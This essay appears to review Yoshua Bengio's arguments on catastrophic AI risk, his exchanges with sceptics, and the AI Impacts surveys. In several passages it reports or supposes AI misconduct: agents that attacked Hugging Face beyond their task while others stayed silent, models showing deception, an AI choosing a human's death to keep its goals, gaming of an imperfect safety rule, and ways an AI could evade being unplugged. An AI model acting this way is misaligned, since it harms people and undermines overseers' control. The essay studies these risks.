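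To combine many people's answers, Bengio recommends calculating the product for each person's set of answers and then averaging the products. This is the right order, and it can make a large difference. If one expert puts A, "B or C" and the failure of the defences at 90% each, and another puts each of them at 10%, their products are 72.9% and 0.1%, which average 36.5%. Averaging their answers first would make every input 50% and the result 12.5%. But 36.5% poorly describes what either expert believes, and nearly all of it comes from the more worried one. The results of such a poll therefore need to include the spread of answers as well as the average.

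Bengio put the poll to some colleagues. In his answer to Q22, he cites "the distribution of responses to the poll from the AI researchers I consulted" as a sign that the missing pieces of superhuman AI may arrive within a decade. He doesn't say in the FAQ how many researchers he consulted, how he chose them or what they answered. Nor does he give these details in his August 2023 post on the psychology of the debate or his July 2024 replies to sceptics. Readers therefore can't judge how representative the responses are or how much the researchers agreed, so the poll adds little to his own opinion.

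When Bengio defended expert polls in 2024, he cited a December 2023 survey of AI researchers instead of his own. This was apparently the survey of 2,778 published researchers by AI Impacts, a Berkeley think tank. Respondents put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 5%, a figure that Bengio calls the median and IT Brew (2024) calls the average. The two can differ widely because a few very worried respondents can raise the average without changing the median. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader explains how she ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, so critics can assess her methods.

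The wording of a question also matters a great deal. An earlier survey, quoted in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, found that 36% of AI researchers believed AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. A person can agree that AI could do this and still think it very unlikely. In the laboratories, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane or a drug. The "3.5%" figure is also less precise than its decimal point suggests. The formula is most useful for showing two people who reach very different totals which event they disagree about.

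### What a thousandfold cut in access would do

Bengio claims, in a parenthesis after the formula, that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability "by almost as much". He gives no calculation, but a simple one can test the claim. Suppose N people or organisations have access to a superhuman AI, and each independently has the same small chance q of using it disastrously. The chance that at least one does so is then 1 − (1 − q)^N.

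| Chance per actor (q) | With a million actors | With a thousand actors | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 0.1% | 0.0001% | About 1,000-fold |
| One in a million | 63% | 0.1% | About 630-fold |
| One in a thousand | Almost 100% | 63% | About 1.6-fold |

Bengio's claim holds if dangerous actors are rare. If one person in a million would use the system for mass murder, a group of a thousand people will almost certainly not include such a person. If one in a thousand would, even a group that small is more likely than not to include one.

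So the claim fits event B much better than event C. Careless engineers are much more common than would-be mass murderers, and an error rate of one in a thousand would be respectable in many professions. Restricting access could stop most malicious users and still leave plenty of organisations able to build a misaligned system by mistake. Bengio partly anticipates this in his answer to Q7, where he wants the people who handle such systems to have high ethical standards and rigorous training, and committees to make the important decisions. If that worked, it would lower q as well as N, but competition among the organisations that kept their access could raise q again.

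Event A also makes access hard to restrict. If a midsize company can afford to build a superhuman AI, governments have to prevent thousands of companies from building their own, not just close customer accounts. Bengio compares AI with nuclear weapons, but the comparison is discouraging because anybody can download software. He would keep the code and trained parameters of the most powerful systems secret and leave their development to neutral international organisations. His model combines the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, with CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries run together.

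### Safety rules for unknown systems

The sceptic in Q3 asks whether anyone could have worked out airplane safety rules before the Wright brothers flew. The sceptic argues that trying to make a superhuman AI safe is a waste of time until people know what one looks like.

Bengio replies that ChatGPT has over 100 million users, so the world is well past the Wright brothers stage. This is a weak reply, because the number of people who use a chatbot is little evidence of how a much more capable system would behave. His better answer is that people proposed controls on atomic power in the 1910s, decades before the bomb, and that international rules on biological agents don't depend on knowing the exact pathogen. Governments could likewise require licences, audits and tests of dangerous capabilities without knowing how future systems will work. Such rules also take years to adopt, so waiting until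 the technology is clear could be too late.

An inspector still has to know what to look for. Bengio acknowledges this difficulty and mentions the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that people can control a technology most easily when they know least about its effects. He doesn't offer a solution.

He also guesses that a superhuman AI would be a large neural network like existing ones, but with more training in "system 2" abilities, the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate reasoning. AI companies have since done roughly this by training language models to work through a problem in steps before answering. His reply to Q3 is stronger today than when he wrote it because researchers can now study systems that resemble the ones he had in mind.

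A related question, Q14, is why anyone would build a system they knew to be unsafe. Bengio answers that people can be greedy, malicious or wrong. He gives the example of the first atomic bomb test in 1945, which went ahead despite some uncertainty about whether it could ignite the atmosphere. The physicists had calculated that this was extremely unlikely, but AI developers have no comparable calculation for a superhuman AI.

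### Understanding, survival and the off switch

The sceptic in Q8 argues that a superhuman AI would understand people's needs and values, so simply instructing it not to harm humanity would solve the alignment problem. Bengio has a good reply, that a system can understand what people want and still not do it. Tax lawyers who look for loopholes, for example, usually know what the legislators intended. Unfortunately, he spends much of the answer on how hard it is to make a machine understand human intentions, though the sceptic has already assumed that a superhuman AI would understand them.

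He is more convincing about how such a gap could arise in training. Companies fine-tune language models by rewarding answers that human judges prefer, which teaches the models to please and convince the judges. Telling the truth is usually the easiest way to do that, but when the judges can't distinguish a true answer from a plausible false one, training may reward deception.

In 2023 this was mostly a theoretical concern. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that by 2026 some leading models had shown early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested). The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 illustrate Q8 more directly, because many of them noted that the attack was outside their task and carried on.

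Q13 is about why a machine would have instincts for survival and domination when engineers could just build tools. Bengio answers that someone may deliberately give an AI a survival goal, or the AI may adopt survival as an instrumental goal. He also compares creating superhuman AI to creating a new species. Humans have driven many other species to extinction, usually without meaning to, and he counts more than 900 extinctions in the past 500 years. In an example he takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people are wiping out gorillas as a side effect of pursuing other things, such as profit.

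The gorilla example shows that a powerful species can destroy a weaker one without hating it. It's less clear that software would compete with people in the same way. Humans and gorillas need the same land, whereas an AI needs electricity and computers, and how much it would take depends on its goals. The comparison works best for a system that always seeks more of something, and whether superhuman AI would do that is the point in dispute.

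Bengio later made the survival argument more precise. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by Fortune, he described experiments that forced an AI to choose between a human life and its own preservation, by which he meant keeping the goals its developers had given it. He said the AI might in some cases choose the human's death. This fits Gallow's analysis, described above, better than the FAQ does, because that analysis supports a tendency for agents to preserve their desires but not themselves. The experiments left the AI no harmless option, so they provide little evidence about how often a real system would face such a choice.

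The sceptic in Q15 proposes simply unplugging a dangerous AI. Bengio relies here on an overview by Oliver Sourbut, one of the people who commented on his draft. Sourbut's obstacles to unplugging are that:

- the AI may gain power too quickly for people to react;
- its gains may be too small or too well hidden for anyone to notice;
- copies may be running on many computers;
- the AI may replicate itself or release something that does, such as a computer virus;
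- people may depend on its services and resist turning it off.

Most of these obstacles arise only if an AI is already very capable or has spread beyond its owner's control, but dependence can arise without either. If a hospital uses an AI to manage patient records, drug orders and staff rotas, its managers can't safely switch it off in the middle of the day, even if they all agree that it is misbehaving. Bengio gives dependence no special weight, though it doesn't require superhuman intelligence and the hospital could reduce it with ordinary backup plans.

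In Q11, Bengio says that keeping an AI off the internet might help but thinks it would not be enough, because the AI could still influence the people who talk to it, and companies make money by deploying their systems widely. In Q23, which he added later, he explains how software without a body could threaten people. An AI with internet access and a bank account could make money by trading and pay people to act for it, including criminals who would not know who was paying them. People could also build robots for it, after which it would no longer need human help. The answer does not address whether an AI could do these things for long without someone noticing and stopping it.

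### Whether good AIs could stop a rogue one

The Center for AI Safety published its newsletter about the May post on 30 May 2023, more than three weeks before the FAQ. A reader commenting on a copy on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Bengio had skipped some key steps. The reader argued that by the time anyone could build a superhuman rogue AI, people would probably have other superhuman or nearly superhuman AIs to help them, and the rogue would have to defeat all of those as well as humanity to cause a catastrophe. The reader said Bengio needed to show that this was likely, for example by arguing that nobody could align the defenders or that attackers have an inherent advantage. Another reader noted that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had included the missing step in his version of the argument.

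A third reader answered that the rogue AI might come first. If AI systems started improving themselves, one could become far more powerful before society had any comparable defenders. An aligned AI would also have to obey restrictions that a rogue AI could ignore.

The objection bears on event D in the poll, which is about defence. But D refers to "existing defensive measures", and the objection is about defences that don't exist yet. Someone who trusts future AI defenders might estimate PD at 0.9 if they can count those defenders and 0.5 if they can't. That choice alone changes the risk fivefold, as in the worked example.

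In Q6 and Q7, Bengio agrees that AI could help defend people, for instance by detecting new pathogens, cyberattacks and fraud. But the defensive systems would themselves have to be safe and aligned, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. He would restrict only superhuman systems that are "not demonstrably safe" and let the others help. Since nobody could yet demonstrate that a superhuman AI was safe, the exception for demonstrably safe systems would at first allow very little.

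Bengio worries most about a sudden jump, in which someone finds a better algorithm, trains it with existing data and computing power, and gets a system far ahead of all others. Having many good AIs of the previous generation might not help much then. He accepts that society has a chance to adapt if progress is gradual. The objection and his reply therefore assume different speeds of progress, and he offers no evidence that a jump is more likely than gradual improvement.

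In his answer to Q20, Bengio suggests that an international organisation should build a safe superhuman AI to protect people from rogue ones. Both sides therefore rely on a good AI, but they disagree over whether many people should have one or only a few closely supervised institutions should.

In July 2024 Bengio added an argument that a majority of good AIs might still lose to a rogue one, because the rogue could choose the form of attack that most favoured the attacker. His main example is a biological weapon. An attacker can develop a pathogen in secret and release it all at once, while the defenders have to find a cure as people die. Human armies rarely use such weapons because the disease may spread to their own side, but an AI can't catch it. Bengio was answering people who had told him that if everyone had a powerful AI, the good ones would win because there are more good people.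 He also replied that a well-meaning owner doesn't guarantee a well-behaved AI.

His case is stronger because the contest is repeated. If defenders have a 99% chance of stopping each catastrophic attack, and the attacks are independent, they have about a 90% chance of stopping all of the first ten but only a 37% chance of stopping all of the first hundred. More defenders help only to the extent that they raise the 99%.

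But the biological example is weaker evidence than Bengio thinks. An AI that killed most people would lose the workers who run its power stations and make its computer chips. Until robots could replace them, it would have a reason for restraint similar to an army's, unless it had no interest in its own future. In other fields, defenders may have the advantage, since a software company can use AI to find and fix weaknesses in its code before anyone else sees it.

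The Hugging Face incident gives a little evidence about whether AIs would police one another. About 500 of the agents stayed out of the attack, but as far as the investigators could tell, none of them tried to alert a human. Nobody had assigned these agents to defend against attacks, so their behaviour is a poor test of a system built for defence. It does suggest that people can't count on an AI to report others just because it isn't taking part.

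### The forecast of 5 to 20 years

Bengio forecasts a range of 5 to 20 years, or 2028 to 2043 counting from June 2023. He gives this range 95% confidence in the FAQ and 90% in his August post.

Either percentage is a remarkably high level of confidence. It leaves at most a 10% chance for all other possibilities combined, including that superhuman AI takes fifty years or never arrives. Yet Bengio also concedes in the FAQ that AI lacks "fundamental pieces" and may need many more decades. He writes that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had shortened his forecast from 20–100 years to 5–20 years. Having just abandoned almost all of his earlier range is also a reason for caution, and he should probably have made the new one wider.

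Even a 20% chance of superhuman AI by 2043 would be a good reason to take precautions, and Bengio himself argues that a small probability is enough when the harm could be enormous.

As of October 2026, the earliest date in Bengio's 2023 range is still more than a year and a half away. His public estimates have become less precise. In Business Today's *Human-Level AI In Just 5 Years* (2026), he says AI could perform most human tasks within five years, or by early 2031, which is well within his 2023 range. He says progress could also be slower if the technology meets unforeseen limits, but he gives no date for that case.

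Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Bengio considered it meaningless to speak of artificial general intelligence reaching human level, because AI systems will be very weak in some ways and yet dangerous in the wrong hands. This is a bigger problem for the August forecast, which was about human-level AI, than for the FAQ, which requires a system to outperform people on a vast array of tasks but not on all of them. Even under the FAQ's definition, two observers in 2028 could disagree about whether the same system outperformed people on enough tasks.

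The AI Impacts survey avoided some of this trouble by also asking about particular achievements. According to IT Brew, its respondents expected an even chance of AI writing a New York Times bestseller within about seven years, and of AI producing a song indistinguishable from a particular artist's within about four. Those dates, around 2030 and 2027, are near the early end of Bengio's range. The estimates concern much narrower abilities than his, but people will be able to check them. Event A in his poll has a firm deadline of June 2033 and a rough price limit, but anyone judging whether it had happened would still have to decide what counts as superhuman.

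## Bengio's 2024 answers to the sceptics, and the sceptics' own essays

In July 2024, a year after the FAQ, Bengio answered the sceptics again in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. By then he had debated many of them and was chairing an international scientific report on AI safety, with a panel from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. He sorted the objections under thirteen headings. He wrote less patiently than in 2023, and this time nobody speaks for the other side. He quotes none of the sceptics, so readers can only check whether he describes their views fairly by reading the sceptics' own writing.

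### Who has to prove what

Bengio gives much the same reply to most of the objections. He argues that there is a compelling case that the race to human-level AI could end badly, and that the stakes are enormous, so anyone who says there is nothing to worry about needs very strong evidence. In his view, many sceptics feel certain but offer only intuitions. He adds that nobody can show how to control even current systems reliably, let alone a superhuman one.

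Later the same month, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in their own newsletter. They hold that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so the burden of justifying the estimate falls on whoever wants a restriction because the risk is high.

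Both sides have a point, because they are thinking of different decisions. Someone who wants no safety research or testing is relying on the risk being negligible, and should have good evidence that it is. Someone who wants to ban a technology also needs good evidence, and high stakes alone don't provide it. Suppose a policy costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk of a catastrophe that has probability p and would cause a loss L. The policy is worth having if p × r × L is greater than C. A huge L can make up for a small p, but it isn't evidence that r is large, or even positive. For example, r would be negative for a licensing law that pushed developers into a country with no safety rules, because the law would make a catastrophe more likely, and its expected harm would grow with L.

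Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk, but they leave the argument for a later essay. A reader commented that people who find forecasts so unreliable can't be very confident that restrictions would increase the risk either. The reader also asked why the two propose that policies must work if the risk is negligible, but not if it is high.

Decision theory does not generally lead to the precautionary principle, though Bengio writes that it does. Decision theory involves weighing a precaution's drawbacks along with everything else, while under a strict precautionary principle the possibility of grave harm is decisive. He does the weighing properly when he answers people who want to speed up AI research for its benefits. He argues that a medical breakthrough that doubled life expectancy would not be worth a risk of everyone dying or losing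 their freedom, and he would rather find the cure for cancer a bit later. That comparison still assumes that going slower makes the result safer. It might, if people spent the extra time on safety research, but high stakes don't guarantee that they would.

### LeCun's objections

LeCun argues mostly on social media and in talks, but a few texts set out his reasoning. In 2022 he posted a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, on OpenReview, a site where researchers can comment on manuscripts. He argues there that larger language models will not reach human-level intelligence. People and animals learn how the world works largely by watching it and acting in it, and they use this knowledge to predict the results of their actions. A model trained on text learns much less about how the world works.

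Bengio agrees that there are gaps and that closing them may need new breakthroughs. But he points out that AlphaGo, a program given the rules of the board game Go, could already plan its moves better than people. The missing step might be to combine that kind of planning with GPT-4's broad knowledge. Nobody can be sure this is decades away, and laws and treaties take years to arrange.

LeCun's objection has weakened since companies began training language models to reason in steps and selling them as agents. It was also never an objection to the idea of catastrophic risk, since his paper proposes a machine that would learn and plan somewhat as people do. If he is right about language models and his design works, there will still be a human-level AI to control.

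LeCun's second objection is that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued this in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article on Scientific American's website. In their view, evolution gave animals a drive to survive, and social animals a drive for status, because those drives helped them reproduce, but engineers have no need to put them into a machine.

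Bengio agrees that it would be a mistake to assume AI systems will share human instincts, but he repeats the FAQ's answer that survival could still become a goal, through human malice or as a means to something harmless. Stuart Russell had made the second point to LeCun in a 2019 discussion on LeCun's Facebook page. He argued that a robot that has to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't fetch anything when it's off. LeCun replied that this reason disappears once the robot has delivered the coffee, and that only very stupid engineers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.

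The first half of LeCun's reply is good, and Bengio's essay doesn't address it. A machine given a short task has little reason to protect its distant future. The second half assumes that nobody would be stupid or malicious enough to give a machine a dangerous goal, but by mid-2023 somebody had already told Chaos-GPT to destroy humanity, if only as a joke. LeCun's doubts about a general drive for power have better support. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Bengio cites, which asked about eleven traits that some leading systems might have in 2043. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait to which the median respondent gave less than an even chance.

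### A goal and an imperfect rule

LeCun's third objection is that engineers can build safe objectives. In his 2022 design, a machine predicts the results of its possible actions and chooses the one with the lowest penalty. Engineers would hard-wire part of the penalty, and the machine could neither change that part nor learn to bypass it. If harming people always carried a very high penalty, the machine would have no reason to do it.

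Bengio's best reply is to people who expect companies to build only well-behaved systems. He supposes that an AI has a main goal, G, and must also respect a safety specification, S. Nobody can write down completely what is unacceptable, so S is an approximation, probably in ordinary language. If the AI can easily achieve G under every reasonable reading of S, there is no problem. If it can't, it has to search for a way to satisfy both, and a capable search is likely to find a reading that fits the words of S but not their purpose.

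Suppose a hospital tells an AI to shorten its waiting list without turning away anyone who needs treatment. The rule causes no trouble while there are enough beds, but when they run out, the easiest solution may be to tighten the definition of "needs treatment". The AI could do this without disliking patients or wanting power. A smarter AI would write a more convincing definition.

The example improves on the climate story in the May 2023 post because it predicts when things will go wrong. Some evidence for the prediction comes from the 2026 experiments described earlier, in which agents took more forbidden shortcuts when they couldn't use the official procedure. The agents broke rules more often than they reinterpreted them, but they did so under the conditions Bengio describes.

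Making S impossible to change would help by stopping a machine from tampering with its own reward, but it wouldn't solve this problem, because any loophole in S would also become permanent. Engineers would need to repair S as they found its faults, much as legislators repair tax law. Bengio doubts that people would get many attempts against a system smarter than the best legal team.

The disagreement over engineered objectives depends on how fast AI would improve. Bengio thinks the step from human-level to superhuman AI might take only months, because one trained system that could do AI research would supply hundreds of thousands of tireless researchers at once. The respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey were much less sure. Their median estimate was a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of matching them at every task, and a 60% chance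 within thirty years. If the change takes thirty years, engineers will have plenty of time to make the repairs LeCun expects.

### Ng's test of GPT-4

Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, writes a regular letter in *The Batch*, his company's newsletter. In a December 2023 letter, he described trying to get GPT-4 to kill everyone. He gave it a pretend function for starting a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions, and added that people were the main cause of those emissions. However he worded the request, GPT-4 never used the function and selected other options, such as running a publicity campaign about climate change.

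This is a fair answer to the crude version of the climate story, in which an AI doesn't understand that people would object to being killed. It provides little evidence about stronger systems or about harm less obvious than nuclear war. GPT-4 also had little reason to choose the war button, since a publicity campaign was an acceptable answer.

Ng's more interesting claim in the letter was that abilities develop slowly. His young daughter had tried to trick him at hide-and-seek, but she whispered the plan so loudly that he heard it. If AI ever learns to deceive people on purpose, he expected people to notice well in advance and have plenty of time to stop it. He was right that there would be early signs of deception, but his expectation that people would stop it in time has held up less well, because OpenAI's agents still attacked Hugging Face months after early cases of deception were widely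 known.

### Open weights and China

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it has learned in training, anyone with suitable hardware can run or retrain it. LeCun and Ng defend this practice. Bengio accepts that publishing current models may do more good than harm, because it lets university researchers study them, but he expects that to change as models improve. A company can't fix a model once people have copied it, and a hostile user can remove its safeguards by retraining it. As a comparison, Bengio asks whether anyone would publish the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus.

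He also accepts that closed models would leave a few organisations with immense power. He would give outside groups a say in running them and let trusted researchers inspect the code without taking it away. He wants elected governments rather than chief executives to decide when a model is too dangerous to publish, but he doesn't say what should count as too dangerous, which a government would need to know. Narayanan and Kapoor use restrictions on open models as their example of a policy that burdens some people more than others, because people who benefit from open models would have to give them up for the sake of a speculative risk.

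On China, Bengio repeats his argument from May 2023 that a rogue AI would endanger both sides, and adds that both governments can afford to fund safety along with new capabilities. A treaty would require each side to check on the other, which is difficult with software. He hopes the few companies making advanced chips could build them to run only approved code, though he admits much cheaper training methods would defeat this. His hope for a treaty is less convincing than his fear that governments will treat a rival's supremacy as the concrete danger and loss of control as speculation.

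### Pascal's wager and the 5%

Some sceptics compare the case for worrying about AI to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that if God exists, an unbeliever stands to lose an eternity in heaven, so it is rational to believe even if God's existence is very unlikely. The expected loss is the probability of the loss multiplied by its size, so if the loss is infinite, any probability above zero makes the expected loss infinite. If human extinction is treated as infinitely bad, the same reasoning could justify devoting unlimited resources to any threat to humanity, however far-fetched.

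Bengio answers that the probability isn't tiny, because the median AI researcher in a survey put it at 5%, and that the losses needn't be infinite to be unacceptable. The second answer is correct, and it means the argument doesn't rely on infinite stakes as Pascal's wager does. With a world population of about 8 billion, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, counting only people alive today. Policymakers can compare that number with others, enormous as it is.

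Once the loss is finite, its probability matters again. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), drawing partly on Wikipedia, lists Bengio's estimate as 20% and LeCun's as below 0.01%. If the list is right, the two friends' estimates differ by a factor of more than 2,000. Even a 0.01% chance would mean 800,000 expected deaths, enough to justify a large research budget but probably not enough to justify stopping a technology that might save as many lives through medicine.

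Bengio isn't entirely consistent about this. In reply to people who want to focus on present harms, he says the stakes are so high that even a low-probability event should demand attention. If "low" can mean arbitrarily low, this is Pascal's wager again, and he needs the 5% figure to avoid it.

### What the survey asked

The figure comes from the survey that AI Impacts ran in October 2023, though Bengio dates it to December. Grace and colleagues invited researchers who had published in six leading AI venues the year before. They offered payment and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people worried about extinction would not be especially likely to respond. About 15% of the roughly 20,000 people invited took part.

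The researchers asked three separate random groups different versions of the extinction question. The first group answered the general version, estimating the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among its 1,321 respondents, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The second group estimated the probability of the same outcome through people's inability to control advanced AI, and its median was 10%. The third group estimated the probability for the next hundred years, and its median was also 5%.

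The difference between the first two medians is odd, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction and so can't be more probable than extinction from AI by any route. One explanation is that a specific story is easier to imagine than a general category. Another is that people answer in round numbers, so a small change in responses can move the median a lot. In the general version 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, compared with 51% in the loss-of-control version, and that four-point difference was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

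Wording had even larger effects elsewhere in the survey. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but their date for the same chance of every occupation being automated was 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, these dates should be close together. About 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research, which suggests that the profession as a whole was not alarmed.

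Self-selection could still have distorted the results, since 85% of the people invited didn't take part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) provides an extreme example of self-selection. It put a slightly altered version of the general question to a Harvard audience who had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, though they answered more than two years after the researchers did.

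Katja Grace, who led the survey, has a good defence against the charge that concerned researchers produced its 5% median. She reports in the AI Impacts FAQ that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of superhuman machines had the same median as everyone else. But this creates a problem for Bengio, who trusts such figures because he thinks experts have absorbed an understanding of the world that they can express as intuition. If people who have barely thought about the subject give the same answer as people who have studied it, the answer probably reflects little expertise.

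### Whether such numbers should count

Narayanan and Kapoor say there are three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it. The first is to use past cases, as an insurer does with accidents among similar drivers. They argue that extinction by AI has no similar cases, and that we can learn little from the industrial revolution or the extinction of animals about whether people could control a superhuman machine. The second is to use a theory, as astronomers do when they work out the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with the record of small ones. They see no comparable theory of AI and its governance. That leaves the third way, personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

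Their main evidence is a 2022 forecasting tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert gave extinction by AI before 2100 a 3% chance, while the median forecaster with an excellent record on other questions gave it 0.38%. The estimate of the AI expert at the 75th percentile was at least 100 times that of the forecaster at the 25th.

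A good track record doesn't settle whom to trust either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true chance of every event. One always reports it, while the other reports 1% whenever the true chance is lower, and so greatly exaggerates the rarest dangers. They forecast separate sets of events, with true chances spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Their methods give different forecasts for only one event in a hundred, and then by at most one percentage point. Under the logarithmic score, a standard way to grade forecasts, it would therefore take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster scored better. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

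This difficulty is less serious than it looks. A rough calculation suggests that about a thousand questions would be enough for a test under the logarithmic score, if both forecasters answered the same questions and all of them were about events with less than a 1% chance. Someone could run such a test with industrial accidents or rare diseases. It still wouldn't show that skill at predicting those events carries over to superhuman AI, so the lack of similar cases is the more serious difficulty.

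Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that AI researchers overestimate the risk, because many joined the field believing that AI would change the world. But researchers could easily underestimate it too, since few people want to think that their life's work might kill everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that there are reasons for underestimation but set them aside because, they argue, the people calling for restrictions have to prove their case.

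Bengio concedes much of this. He writes that one can trust the 5% "to some extent", roughly as one trusts economists' combined long-term predictions, and that such figures aren't enough to drive policy on their own. He still thinks they are an important signal. Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore such surveys altogether.

Grace's FAQ suggests a more modest use of the survey. People used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, and the survey shows that this is false. That conclusion requires only that the respondents reported their opinions honestly. But Bengio treats the 5% as a measurement of the danger when he answers the Pascal objection, and by his own account it isn't reliable enough for that.

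### The follow-up survey

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 2,052 of the 19,874 people invited replied, and 1,580 remained after the researchers removed people they had invited by mistake.

| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
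| Respondents | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| General extinction question, median | 5% | 10% |
| General extinction question, mean | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Even chance that machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | 2042 |
| Even chance that every occupation can be automated | 2116 | 2098 |
| Most optimistic if AI progress were slower | 35% | 34% |
| Most optimistic if AI progress were faster | 39% | 34% |

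Opinion moved much less than the doubled median suggests. Across the three versions of the question, 51% of respondents in 2024 gave at least 10%, compared with about 47% in 2023, and the mean rose by only about two percentage points. The spread of answers matters more than this shift. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania gives the 2024 quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

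The higher estimates did not produce much more support for slowing down either, although the share who preferred much slower progress rose from 5% to 9%. But Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. AI Impacts asked which speed would make respondents most optimistic, not whether they favoured a slowdown, so the gap between the surveys may not mean that so many people changed their minds. The 2024 answers were also well over a year old when they were published, and people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to compile its list.

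### Whether extinction talk crowds out present harms

People have asked Bengio to stop talking about catastrophe because it takes attention away from the harm AI is already doing to human rights. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the same complaint from critics of the AI Impacts survey, who want more discussion and regulation of discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Bengio replies that nobody tells climate campaigners to keep quiet because they draw attention away from exploited children. He adds that people worried about catastrophe and people worried about current harm both want governments to regulate AI, and would do better to unite against the companies that don't want regulation.

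The climate comparison shows that a society can discuss two problems at once, but not that each gets as much attention as it would without the other. Unlike most claims in this debate, the claim about attention can be tested by experiment. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that did so. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence, a cause of harm today or a source of benefits, and then said how much various risks worried them. DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities, says the participants came from the United States and Britain. Hoes put their number at 10,800 in a post quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*.

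The existential headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but they stayed just as worried about immediate harms, which were the greater worry throughout. The experiments had enough participants that they would probably have detected a large drop in concern about immediate harms, so they are good evidence against the simplest form of the objection, that frightening people about the future makes them care less about the present.

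But a survey participant can rate job losses and extinction as equally alarming without having to choose between them, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and parliamentary committees have limited time. The critics worry mostly about competition for that space and time, and for research money. The experiments also measured the effect of a few headlines, not of years of coverage. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

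The AI Impacts surveys are consistent with her result. Portfolio reports that in 2024, 83% of the researchers thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals, even though their estimates of extinction risk were high. In a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in a free-text answer. This is probably the survey that Grace criticises in the AI Impacts FAQ for its 4% response rate. But the two surveys' findings are compatible, since a person can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about something that is already happening.

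Concern doesn't necessarily lead to action, either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI policy, argue that messages about extinction have not kept the public mobilised, and that people respond better to threats to their jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, Bengio's warnings may harm the campaign against present abuses less than his critics fear, but they may also do less to help his own campaign.

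## Bengio's posts on AI without goals, and the papers that followed

While arguing with sceptics, Bengio was also developing the Scientist AI, the goal-free system he first proposed in a blog post in May 2023. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem about how likely such a system is to turn out dangerous.

| Date | Text | Form | What it added |
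|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | *AI Scientists: Safe and Useful AI?* | Post | The basic proposal |
| February 2024 | *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI* | Post | A rule for rejecting risky actions |
| August 2024 | *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* | Preprint, announced in a post; reviewed conference paper in July 2025 | Theorems and a small simulation |
| February 2025 | *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* | Preprint | The case for a whole research programme |
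| July 2026 | *Safety from Honesty* | Preprint | An argument about what training produces |

### A scientist who never does experiments

In the May 2023 post, Bengio compares the AI he proposes to a theoretical physicist who reads everything and never runs an experiment. The system would propose theories to explain the available data, and people would decide how to use those theories. It could help people understand diseases or find materials that capture carbon dioxide, but it couldn't do chores such as washing the dishes.

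An AI that pursues a goal may adopt harmful subgoals, as Bengio argued later that month in his post on rogue AI. A system without a goal has no subgoals, so it has no reason to deceive people or stop them from switching it off. Its developers also don't have to work out how to give it the right values. Bengio therefore thinks the design avoids the alignment problem altogether.

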